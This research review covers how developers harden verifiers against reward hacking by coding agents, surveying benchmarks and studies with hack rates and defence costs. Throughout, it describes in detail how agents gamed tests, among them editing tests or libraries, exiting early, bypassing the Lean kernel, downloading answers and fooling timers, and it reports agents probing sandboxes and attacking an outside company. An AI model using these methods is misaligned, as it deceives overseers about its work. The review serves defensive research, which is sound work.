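Designers can hide the verifier's files by keeping the tests out of the container until the model has finished, so the model can't read the expected answers and copy them into its function. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark that compares coding agents with senior engineers, gives the agent no project history from before its starting point and adds the grading rubric to the container only after the agent's turn.

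Sometimes the model needs to see tests, for example to learn what format an answer should have. If the test files are read-only, the model can run them but can't change an expected output from 2 to 3. It can still read the expected output and write a function that returns 2 for exactly those test inputs.

The tests run on Python, so the model could alter Python instead of the tests. A model running as an unprivileged user, without administrator rights, can't replace system programs or open files reserved for the administrator. But it can change libraries in its own folders, or leave a process running that interferes when the tests start.

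A separate verifier environment deals with both problems, because only the function moves to the new container. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* describes an automatic way to choose which files to copy. The method runs the task's reference solution in a throwaway container and lists the files that the solution changes. Repeated attacks then test the result.

A network block stops the model from downloading a published solution. System-call limits restrict which requests a program can make to the core of the operating system, blocking rarely used ones that could let the model break out of its container and reach tests stored on the host machine.

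If scoring uses a clean copy of the tests, edits to the workspace copy don't affect the score. A separate verifier normally uses a clean copy. Without a separate verifier, the original tests still run on a Python installation that the model may have altered.

The model could also write a function that ends the test program with a normal exit code as soon as a test calls it. A scorer that checks only the exit code would count this as a pass. A scorer that fails closed gives no reward unless it has a record of every test running and passing.

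Dropping crashed attempts from the results would make crashing better than failing during training. If a quarter of a group's attempts pass, an attempt that fails without crashing scores 0.25 below the average, so training discourages it, but a dropped attempt has no effect. A model that crashed the verifier on attempts likely to fail would avoid the penalty.

Even with every measure in place, the model can guess which cases the tests are likely to check and write a function that handles just those, and only better tests prevent this.

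### Seven conditions for a trustworthy score

To compare the measures, researchers need a list of the ways a score can go wrong. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) set out seven conditions in *BenchShield*, a system for checking whether agents' scores can be trusted. The last column of the table applies them to the counting task.

| Condition | What it requires | A breach in the counting task |
|---|---|---|
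| Observation | Protected information stays hidden from the agent | The model reads the expected answer |
| Authority | The agent controls nothing that belongs to the scoring | The model edits the tests or the Python they run on |
| Handoff | Only declared files reach the verifier | An extra file changes how the tests load |
| Reward provenance | The score comes from the verifier's own output | A leftover process writes the score file |
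| Failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and malformed results earn nothing | An early exit counts as a pass |
| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files give nothing away | The model finds the answers in an earlier attempt's log |
| Semantic adequacy | A pass means what the designers intended | A function that handles only the tested cases passes |

Zheng and colleagues selected 456 of more than 31,000 public agent runs from three benchmarks for close review, with three people judging each one. They found 419 separate hacks in 314 of the runs (69%). The 69% doesn't show how often agents hack in general, because the researchers kept only runs with complete records and the collection includes hacks that someone had deliberately elicited. Of the 456 runs, 383 came from the maintainers' own checks on a single benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3.

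Agents usually did some honest work before attempting a hack. The median hack began 60% of the way through a run and first succeeded at 76%. Checking the container at the start would show which routes for hacking were open, but not whether the agent would use them.

Many hacks broke more than one condition. In 24 of them, the agent took control of part of the scoring system and used it to forge the score. In another 21, it used that control to make a failed evaluation count as a pass. Preventing the agent from taking control could therefore stop such a hack even if the verifier still counted failed evaluations as passes.

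### What each measure would have removed

A task package is a task together with its environment and tests. For the 178 packages with at least one confirmed hack, Zheng and colleagues assessed what each of six measures would have prevented if used alone. They counted a package as fixed on a condition only if the measure would have stopped every recorded hack that broke that condition. For example, if two agents had edited the tests and a third had altered a library, a measure that stopped only the test edits would not have fixed the package.

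A separate verifier had by far the largest effect and would have fixed 82–95% of the exposed packages on each of the first four conditions. Hiding the verifier's files achieved most of this effect for observation, so most leaks came from files left where the agent could read them.

Read-only task files would have fixed about a third of packages on authority. The remaining hacks used altered libraries, running services or the submitted work itself. An unprivileged user would have fixed about half on both observation and authority. Network blocks and system-call limits would each have fixed 2%, and starting every attempt in a fresh environment would have fixed none.

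None of the measures fixed failure handling or semantic adequacy, which depend on how the verifier interprets a result, regardless of who can access the verifier.

Each of these percentages covers only one condition, so it is not the share of tasks that a measure would make safe. If a package's tests are both editable and weak, a separate verifier stops the agent from editing them, but the agent can still pass by exploiting their weakness. Weak criteria were among the most common causes of hacking in Terminal-Bench 3.

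The figure for network blocks is low partly because nearly all the hacks in the collection used files and programs inside the container. A block would probably matter more for tasks taken from well-known public projects, since their answers may be easy to find online.

The biggest limitation is that Zheng and colleagues traced past hacks without rerunning the agents. An agent that found the tests missing might have solved the task honestly or looked for another hack. If agents switch to other hacks, a measure reduces hacking by less than this analysis suggests.

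Zhong and colleagues reran agents on their impossible coding tasks with the tests hidden. Cheating fell to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks, where seeing the tests helps with honest work. Making the tests read-only restored most of the honest performance and stopped the models from editing them. This worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests, so it did not always switch to another method. GPT-5 and o3 had used a wider range of methods, and read-only files do not prevent special-casing or the use of objects that count as equal to anything.

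The near-zero result is partly due to how the tasks were designed. Passing their tests requires a particular wrong answer, which a model has almost no chance of guessing if it can't see the tests. On an ordinary task, a model may correctly guess the common test cases without seeing them and handle only those.

Zhong and colleagues also tested the effect of feedback by comparing a single submission with several, where the model learned after each one which tests had failed. The extra submissions raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. Withholding feedback would therefore reduce cheating somewhat, but would also slightly lower honest performance.

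### Hacks that passed an isolated verifier

Two of the runs that Zheng and colleagues reviewed earned full reward from a verifier that ran in a separate environment. In the first, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel makes the final check. The agent switched on a debugging option that skips the kernel, then submitted an invalid proof. The verifier applied the agent's changes, rebuilt the project from scratch and gave full reward.

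The agent never touched the verifier's container. The option that disabled the check was in the proof file, which the verifier had to accept because it was the work being checked. Banning that option would stop this hack but not others that use similar settings. A sounder rule is that the verifier takes its settings only from its own files and accepts only the proof from the agent.

In the second run, the agent had to work out which telephone billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the public project the task came from, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. All ten tests passed. Another agent solved the same task from the records and received the same reward. A verifier that checks only the finished file can't distinguish the two solutions, however well isolated it is. Blocking network access or keeping the answers off the internet would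 have stopped this hack.

Submitted programs give agents another way to tamper. In one task, an agent had to write a program that would plan the movements of a two-legged robot. Its program contained a function that would rewrite the verifier's model of the robot, making the robot's parts almost weightless so that nearly any movement would pass. The agent wrote only its own files during its turn, but the verifier's model would change later, when the verifier ran the program.

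Zheng and colleagues also describe verifiers that load submitted files with pickle, a Python format whose files can run code when loaded. The plain-data handoff described earlier would prevent this.

The separation can also have a hole that the task's designer can't see. In one task, an agent working as an unprivileged user found that the service managing its container accepted commands without a password. The agent used the service to place a file in a folder reserved for the administrator. The verifier rejected the file and the agent scored zero. The service belonged to the sandbox provider and did not appear in any of the task's files, so other tasks on the same system could have had the same hole.

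### Why one lock closes one route

Atinafu and Cohen tested two safeguards, separately and together. Their agents had to improve small machine-learning programs that predict credit risk, recognise images or classify the sentiment of sentences. The agents could cheat by editing the scoring code or by letting the program learn from the held-out test data. The first safeguard computed the score with an unmodified copy of the scoring code, and the second blocked access to the test data while the program was learning.

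The researchers first ran a script that attempted both cheats in every episode. They ran it 120 times under each arrangement with each of two language models, and the results were the same for both models.

| Arrangement | Editing the scoring code worked | Learning from the test data worked |
|---|---|---|
| No locks | 100% | 100% |
| Pristine scoring code | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% |
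| Both locks | 0% | 0% |

A program can still read a data file when it is scored with pristine code, and can still edit the scoring code when the file is blocked. The script made no choices, so the table shows that the locks work as designed but not how an agent would respond to them. The second lock can also miss a file that the program opens through a separate process, because it monitors files from inside the program.

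Agents asked only to improve the result tampered with the scoring code in about half of episodes and never tried to read the test data. With pristine scoring, no compromised score got through, because by design the reported score always comes from the pristine code.

The tampering rate of about 50% may reflect how many episodes Atinafu and Cohen ran with each version of the agent. They pooled two versions, with equal numbers of episodes, and don't give separate rates. The combined rate was about 50% with both language models, although one model has more than six times as many parameters as the other. If one version always tampered and the other never did, the combined rate would be exactly 50% with either model because the researchers ran equal numbers of each version. In that case, running three times as many episodes with the version that tampers as with the other would have produced a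 rate of 75%. Other patterns also fit the results, such as tampering in three of the six combinations of agent and task.

The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion. Both are smaller and older than the models developers now use as agents, so the rate is a poor guide to what current agents would do. The results for the locks depend more on file access than on the model, so they apply better to current agents.

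Pristine scoring made the median episode roughly 25–31% longer when agents acted on their own. When the agent changed nothing, both locks together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to agents running evaluations repeatedly, each of which required extra trusted checks. The percentage increase would probably be much smaller for an agent that works for hours and is scored once.

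### What agents did in a hardened environment

Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measures what agents do when an honest solution exists but a shortcut is available. The tasks include searching logs, cleaning data and speeding up programs, in up to seven linked steps. Rates of hacking ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, across 13 models released before 2026. (The 22.3% given earlier is DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate on harder versions of the tasks.)

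In one task, o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls. Instead, o3 listed the files, noticed an index meant for the grader and copied the answers in two calls. With the index removed, o3 solved the task properly.

DeepSeek-V3, which shares DeepSeek-R1-Zero's architecture and initial training on text, hacked in only 0.6% of cases. After that initial training, V3 learned mainly from example answers, and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. Thaman considers the gap strong evidence that training dominated by reinforcement learning is associated with more hacking, but not proof that reinforcement learning caused it, because the models differ in other ways. V3 received other training that R1-Zero did not, which may have discouraged shortcuts, and R1-Zero reasons at length before acting. The Claude models were also trained partly with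 reinforcement learning but hacked in 0% of cases, which counts against a simple rule that reinforcement learning leads to hacking.

The exact rates also warrant some caution. The benchmark gives each model about 70 scored attempts in each of four families of tasks, so the lowest nonzero rate in any family should be above 1%. The published rates for DeepSeek-V3 are between 0.4% and 0.8% in every family. This discrepancy is far too small to explain the gap between the sibling models, but small differences between models may mean little.

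Thaman tested four hardening measures on the models. The first removed files that the task did not need. The second varied file names or added a random code that had to appear in later results. The third checked that the agent had completed each step. The fourth, a bundle called hardened boundaries, put the grader outside the agent's environment, protected its files and made it reject malformed output.

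| Condition | Rate of hacking | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 6.5% | – |
| Fewer accessible files | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Random names or codes | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Step checks | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Hardened boundaries | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

The 87.7% figure is a relative reduction averaged across all 13 models, and corresponds to a fall of 5.7 percentage points. The honest success rate hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. Because the agents attempted the hardened tasks, this result is better evidence against wholesale switching than an analysis of past hacks.

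The four measures overlap, since their separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the original tampering rate of 6.5%. If each had cut the remaining tampering by the same proportion as it did alone, the combined rate would have been about 1.3%. The actual rate was lower, at 0.8%, perhaps because agents sometimes switched to another route when only one was closed.

The starting rate is also higher than 4.6%, the simple average of the 13 models' published rates. A mixture of standard and harder tasks would produce a figure between the two, but the difference makes it unclear which tasks the hardening test covered.

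Thaman found that hardened boundaries reduced all hacking by 41.5%. Zheng and colleagues credit a separate verifier with 82–95%, but that figure is the share of packages fixed on a particular condition, not a reduction in all hacking. The most common hack in Thaman's benchmark was to skip a step and invent its result, which an agent can do without accessing the verifier. Checking each step targets this hack directly.

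### Combining the measures

Each measure leaves some routes to tampering open, so designers now tend to combine several. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent builds on its own code over 5 to 15 engineering requests. After each request, a verifier in a separate container receives a copy of the workspace. It rebuilds the software from source, because a program the agent has already built might not match the source code. It also runs the agent's code as an unprivileged user and stops the agent's processes before computing the score.

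Early versions of the verifiers lacked some of these protections. In one, a background process replaced the score with a 1, so Zeng and colleagues sent the score through a channel that the agent can't write to. In another, a submitted program read the expected outputs from the verifier's files and passed 62 of 133 cases, so they made the outputs readable only by the administrator.

A third hack, in a task to speed up encryption code, stored the answers to inputs it had already seen. This made one function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The hack did not alter the timing program, so no separation would have helped. Instead, the verifier now changes the inputs every time it measures the speed.

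In *sudo L7*, a language model does the grading, which gives an agent more ways to tamper with the grade. For example, the agent could leave a file of instructions in the workspace for the grader to follow. The grader ignores such files, and the framework takes the grade directly from the grader's output instead of from a file that the agent could change. The framework also records warning signs, such as a score file that existed before grading began.

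The next table lists the eight measures from the counting task. Figures for packages come from Zheng and colleagues. Most drawbacks listed without figures are expected from how the measures work.

| Measure | Route it closes | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden verifier files | Reading expected answers | Most of a separate verifier's effect on observation; near-zero cheating on impossible tasks | Lower honest performance, as measured by Zhong and colleagues |
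| Read-only task files | Editing the tests | About a third of packages fixed on authority | Agents can't adapt the supplied tests |
| Unprivileged user | Replacing system programs, opening locked files | About half of packages fixed on observation and authority | Agents can't install system software |
| Separate verifier | Altered programs, leftover processes, undeclared files | 82–95% of packages fixed on each of the first four conditions | A second container for each attempt; running services are harder to test |
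| Network block | Downloading answers | 2% of packages fixed | No online documentation or downloads |
| System-call limits | Breaking out of the container | 2% of packages fixed | Some low-level tools stop working |
| Pristine scoring code | Editing the workspace's scoring code | Compromised episodes fell from about 50% to 0% for Atinafu and Cohen | Median episode 25–31% longer with active agents |
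| Failing closed | Earning credit from crashes or missing results | No separate estimate; part of the bundle that cut hacking by 41.5% | Honest attempts earn nothing when the verifier breaks |

### From evaluation to training

All of these figures come from evaluations, in which the model's weights stay fixed. A model in training may try the same routes at different rates, and those rates may shift because reward changes what the model tries. The earlier experiments with rewritable tests suggest that a route few agents use in an evaluation could become common in training if it works once on a hard task.

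Hardening cut the hack rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, but training could still reinforce the hacks that remain. Suppose each task gets a group of 32 attempts, every attempt has the same independent chance of a hack, and every hack earns reward. At the 6.5% rate, 88% of groups would contain at least one rewarded hack, and at 0.8%, 23% still would. The number of hacks falls to about an eighth, but the number of groups in which training can reinforce a hack falls only to about a quarter. Real hacks probably cluster in particular tasks, which would lower both percentages, and some of the recorded hacks earned no reward.

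A measure that completely blocks one way of tampering carries over to training better than one that makes hacking rarer. If no action by the model can change the scoring code, the code is as safe over 32,000 attempts as over one. But the developer has to apply the measure to every task, including tasks that a language model generated and nobody has inspected.

Developers use such measures in training. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes isolated tasks, network restrictions and a filter that blocks forbidden commands before they run. The agent receives a message about each blocked command and can carry on with the task. The developers then audit for hacks that got through and exclude confirmed cases from training. As with crashed attempts, exclusion avoids reinforcing a hack but doesn't discourage it, so the model may keep trying.

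Running the full audit by Zheng and colleagues on every attempt would be expensive. It combines system records with several language-model reviewers and costs $5–10 per run, or $160,000–320,000 for 1,000 tasks with 32 attempts each. In their tests, it never certified a deliberate hack as clean, and 96% of its verdicts were correct, although it gave no verdict in about one case in eight. The part that uses only system records is cheap enough to run on every attempt because it needs no language model, but it can't establish whether a correct-looking answer came from honest work. A developer could run that part on every attempt and reserve the full audit for passing attempts on tasks where nearly every other attempt failed, because training reinforces those passes most strongly.

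## Whether separation holds against more capable models

Everitt and colleagues predicted that isolation would fail as learners became more capable. Researchers could test this by closing the known routes to the reward machinery and then having a stronger model look for new ones. Counting the hacks that models have already found can't test the prediction.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, an October 2026 study by Chong Zeng, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, spent up to 15 rounds strengthening the verifiers of command-line tasks. Three stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then tried to cheat the verifiers.

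### Attack and repair by a weaker model

The process begins with the automatic separation described earlier, which uses the reference solution to list the files that may pass into a fresh container for scoring. The first list is generous and usually includes the whole working directory, so that honest solutions still work.

In each round, one copy of Luna, the hacker, gets three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task. It can read the verifier's code and the list of copied files but can't edit them. This access is meant to make up for Luna being weaker than later attackers. If an attack succeeds, another copy of Luna, the fixer, studies it and changes the verifier, the agent's environment or the list of files. In the next round, the hacker attacks the repaired version. The loop normally stops when all three attempts fail, or after the fifteenth round.

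A fixer could block every attack by writing a verifier that accepts nothing, so each repair has to pass three checks. First, a model reviews the change and rejects it if it hides tests, weakens them or alters what counts as finishing the task. Next, every stored honest solution must still pass when replayed. Finally, a fresh copy of Luna has to solve the task without seeing the verifier or the reference solution.

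The fresh attempt can catch a mistake that the replay misses. In a task to write an image classifier, one repair shortened the list of copied files, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. But a new honest solution needed a file that was no longer on the list, so the check rejected the repair and the fixer put the file back. Opus 5's honest success rate ended at 71.2% when the loop ran without any of the three checks, compared with 91.2% with all three.

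### Results on 102 tasks

The main test used 102 tasks from Terminal Bench. Each model attempted each task three times in each condition. For attacks, the table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that earned full reward without completing the task.

| Model and condition | Original | Separated | Separated and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, attacking without the verifier's code | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
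| GPT-5.6 Sol, attacking without the code | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacking without the code | 23.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, attacking with the code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, attacking with the code | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacking with the code | 83.3% | 78.4% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, solving honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, solving honestly | 90.5% | 91.2% | 92.5% |
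| Gemini 3.1 Pro, solving honestly | 80.7% | 81.4% | 79.1% |

Without the code, separation more than halved the rate of successful attacks by Opus 5 and Sol, and repair more than halved it again. Separation made much less difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, perhaps because fewer of its successful attacks depended on altering the test software. Honest success stayed within about two percentage points of its original level for all three models.

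The prompt told the attackers that they were authorised testers whose job was to pass without doing the work. If they found no way to cheat, they were to stop instead of solving the task. The researchers had also chosen tasks that Luna could both solve and hack. The figures therefore show how often a determined model can find a way to cheat, but are little evidence of how often a model would look for one. Zheng and colleagues' BenchShield separates these questions, with one verdict for an exposed route and another for evidence that an agent tried to use it. Another weakness is that Sol judged which rewarded attempts, including its own, were hacks.

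The remaining successes were concentrated in a few tasks. Opus 5's 12.1% rate represents 37 successful attacks on 18 tasks. If every task had been equally vulnerable, about 33 would have had at least one successful attack. On most tasks, all three attempts failed, but on those 18, Opus 5 succeeded in cheating about two times in three.

Three attempts are not many, though. A model that could cheat on a task 5% of the time would fail in all three attempts 86% of the time. In a training group of 32 attempts, a model trying equally hard would succeed at least once 81% of the time.

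Later rounds of repair also helped less. When Opus 5 attacked without the code, the first five rounds lowered its success rate from 30.1% to 13.1%, and the next ten lowered it by only one more point. But when it had the code, its success rate was still falling, from 72.9% after five rounds to 63.1% after fifteen.

Results were worse on 155 tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks like those developers use for training. There, Opus 5 without the code still succeeded in 62.8% of attempts after separation and 35.1% after repair. Repair also made honest work harder, lowering Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate from 92.5% to 84.5%.

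### The Astropy task

A separate container can fail to protect scoring if too much is copied into it. In one task, from the Python astronomy library Astropy, the agent had to fix a function that works out which outputs of a combined mathematical model depend on which inputs. The automatic separation moved scoring to a fresh container but copied the agent's whole working directory there. Test files that the agent had submitted could then replace the genuine ones, so the agent could change the reward rule without access to the verifier's container.

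Luna's first repair narrowed the handoff to the one file the agent was supposed to fix, and gave the verifier its own tests. The next attack used that file. Because the tests ran the submitted code alongside their own, the submitted code could disable a function from NumPy, a standard numerical library, that the tests used to compare results. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, but the hacker found a way to overwrite that too. The fixer then wrote the comparisons directly into the tests.

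Later attacks worked by making up answers for the tested cases, skipping tests or ending the program early. After the repairs, the verifier checked correctness independently and required every test to run. The plain-data handoff described earlier would have protected the comparison function from the start, but it would not have stopped the made-up answers.

The researchers also collected attacks on the separated version in advance and repaired it once. Opus 5, given the code, cheated the repaired version in all three attempts because the tests still relied on NumPy's comparison function. It failed to cheat the version that Luna had repaired repeatedly, also in three attempts.

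### Access to the verifier and knowledge of it

Separation works well against attacks that need direct access to the reward machinery. In a further condition, the researchers gave the attackers eight published methods of tampering, such as replacing the programs that run the tests. With these hints, Opus 5 succeeded in 95.4% of attempts on the original tasks and 18.3% after separation. Sol's rate fell from 88.2% to 3.9%. After separation, all three models did worse with the hints than without them, probably because the hints described methods that no longer worked.

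An attacker that has read the verifier's code knows exactly what the verifier checks and can build its attack into the work it submits, which has to cross the boundary. When the models had the code, Opus 5's success rate barely changed after separation, and Sol's rose by 7.5 points, though the study does not explain the rise.

The contrast is sharper in KernelBench, where models write programs for graphics processors (GPUs) and earn reward for speed. Here separation included a timer that ran outside the submitted program. Separation cut Opus 5's success rate from 93.1% to 3.1% when it did not have the code, but only from 98.1% to 92.5% when it did. After repairs by GPT-5.6 Terra, another of the weaker models, Opus 5's success rate with the code was still 81.1%.

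In one KernelBench task, the model had to average the numbers in a large array. Terra made five repairs, then found no further attack, so the loop marked the task as robust. Opus 5 still cheated on it by moving the calculation to the computer's main processor. The timer measured only work on the GPU, so the program looked extremely fast without Opus 5 having to tamper with the timer.

Separation still matters against an attacker that has read the code. Opus 5 with the code succeeded in 92.8% of attempts against the repair loop alone, 96.1% against separation alone, and 63.1% against both. If each measure had cut success by the same proportion as it did alone, the combined rate would have been about 90%. Repairs seem to last only when the attacker can't change the programs they rely on. But 63.1% is still high, and Opus 5 with the code cheated at least once on 72% of the tasks.

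### What a policy in training knows about its verifier

Whether 12.1% or 63.1% is the better guide to training depends on how much a policy learns about its verifier. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), who describe an earlier version of the loop in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, assume that a model in training never sees the verifier's code. If so, 12.1% is the more relevant figure.

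Unlike the attackers in these studies, a policy in training receives reward for thousands of attempts. Each pass or fail reveals at most the answer to one yes-or-no question. But many tasks share the same test software, and every attempt updates the same weights, so what the policy learns on one task can help with others.

A model that can't read the benchmark's code may also discover an exploit by chance during a long training run. KernelBench calculates a program's speed-up by dividing the reference program's time by the submitted program's time, so an attacker can raise its score by slowing down the reference. Zhong, Segal and colleagues report that, on one task, attackers with the code did this twice, while none of 49 attempts without the code did. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 attempts without the code would use this trick. A test of 49 attempts would have a 95% chance of missing it, but a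 training run of 32,000 attempts would include it about 32 times, and training would reinforce it.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much a policy learns about a hidden verifier during agentic training. The hardening study leaves the effects on training to future work. EleutherAI plans to test whether removing only easy exploits helps keep hacking from emerging.

Related evidence is mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that learned to answer medical and science questions while another language model scored their answers against a list of criteria. A stronger panel of judges then checked the criteria that a model had just learned to meet. With GPT-OSS-120B as the scorer, the panel rejected 15–21% of these in medicine and 19–28% in science, and the share did not rise over training. The models earned some undeserved credit,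 but they did not get steadily better at exploiting the scorer's mistakes.

Other studies found that what models learn about scoring carries over to new tasks. Khalifa and colleagues' *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate on a separate coding benchmark rose from 3% to 38% after training on number puzzles with rewritable tests. The model used different methods on the benchmark, so it had learned more than the flaws of one verifier. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that models that carried memory from one game to the next tended to keep hacking once they had started, even though their weights did not change.

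Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an example from a commercial training run. In February 2026, its model Mythos Preview began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, including on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. It had apparently picked up the habit on tasks that did. Anthropic undid three days of training and changed the tasks. The model had carried a crude and sometimes wrong idea of its scorer from one task to another.

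Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested how much a model's beliefs about its grader affect its behavior in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They trained one copy of a model on invented documents which implied that graders reward one coding style while another authority, such as the developer, wants the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference between the copies' code showed how far the model followed the grader. This difference tended to grow over the course of reinforcement learning in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved before any safety training.

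The beliefs in that experiment came from documents, so the result does not show that o3 had worked out how its real verifier operated. It does suggest that o3 would have made more use of such knowledge late in training than early on. The result is also evidence against the strongest form of Turner's view, although writing code to suit a grader falls far short of taking control of the reward.

A direct experiment would train a policy against a hidden verifier, then tell it to cheat on new tasks that use the same test software. Two copies of the model without this training would attack the same tasks, one with the verifier's code and one without. On the separated Terminal Bench tasks, Opus 5's success rate was 96.1% with the code and 30.1% without it. The closer the trained policy came to the higher rate, the more it would resemble an attacker that had seen the code.

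Capable agents may also try to obtain this knowledge themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked an outside company, apparently to learn how they were being scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Developers should therefore treat the verifier's secrecy as another barrier that can fail.

### The trend across model generations

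Existing comparisons don't show whether separation is becoming less effective as models become more capable. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that hacks have become more sophisticated but that results are mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found that more capable models generally hack more often, except for GPT models. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same set-up.

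*SpecBench* (2026) points the other way. It compares agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests of the same software. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests, but stronger models had a smaller gap between the two scores because more of their software worked. Even the strongest models had some gap.

All these rates depend on both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do, so a model that could get past a barrier but never tries scores the same as one that can't. The rates also combine exploits of weak tests with tampering, and only tampering is direct evidence of whether isolation fails.

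Anthropic reports that reducing reward hacking in training is getting harder, and Qi, Wright and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow as models become smarter. These judgements come from people with access to large training runs, but they are not measurements of how well separation holds. When Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations, it found models exploiting badly configured sandboxes, but none breaking through the sandbox itself to reach something outside.

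How well separation works in training may also affect how hard later models try to get around it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments it knew were hackable. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its sandbox and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This fits the earlier prediction that a model trained with its scorer out of reach would tamper less when given the chance, although Anthropic did not test separation alone.

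KernelBench allows a rough comparison between two generations of attacker. In June 2026, Zhong, Segal and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.7's success rate at cheating the verifier fell from 61% to 0% after a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, repaired it. In the October study, Opus 5's rate fell from 93.1% to 0% after separation and repair. Neither attacker could read the verifier's code. The results are encouraging for separation because the newer model was much better at cheating the original verifier but no better at cheating the hardened one. However, the June test covered only one task, and the October version had stronger defences.

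Developers harden tasks with the models they have, then use those tasks to train the next generation. Researchers should therefore track how well each new generation can attack tasks that the previous one hardened. They could keep a fixed collection of tasks, have each generation harden a fresh copy, and tell the best model of the next generation to cheat on that copy. The hardening study's model fees were about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task, excluding some calls, so repeating the process would be affordable.

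If the attack success rate stayed level or fell from one generation to the next, the defences would be keeping up, which would favour separation. If it kept rising even though the hardening models had also improved, the case for changing incentives would be stronger. The attackers should attempt each set of tasks both with and without the verifier's code, in case a result depends on keeping the code secret.

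Researchers would also need to record how the attacks worked. If a growing share of them broke through the containers, that would directly support Everitt and colleagues' prediction. If a growing share came inside submitted work instead, developers would need narrower handoffs and better tests. Changing the incentive would help with those attacks only if the new reward depended on something other than the same tests, such as the overseer's approval in MONA.
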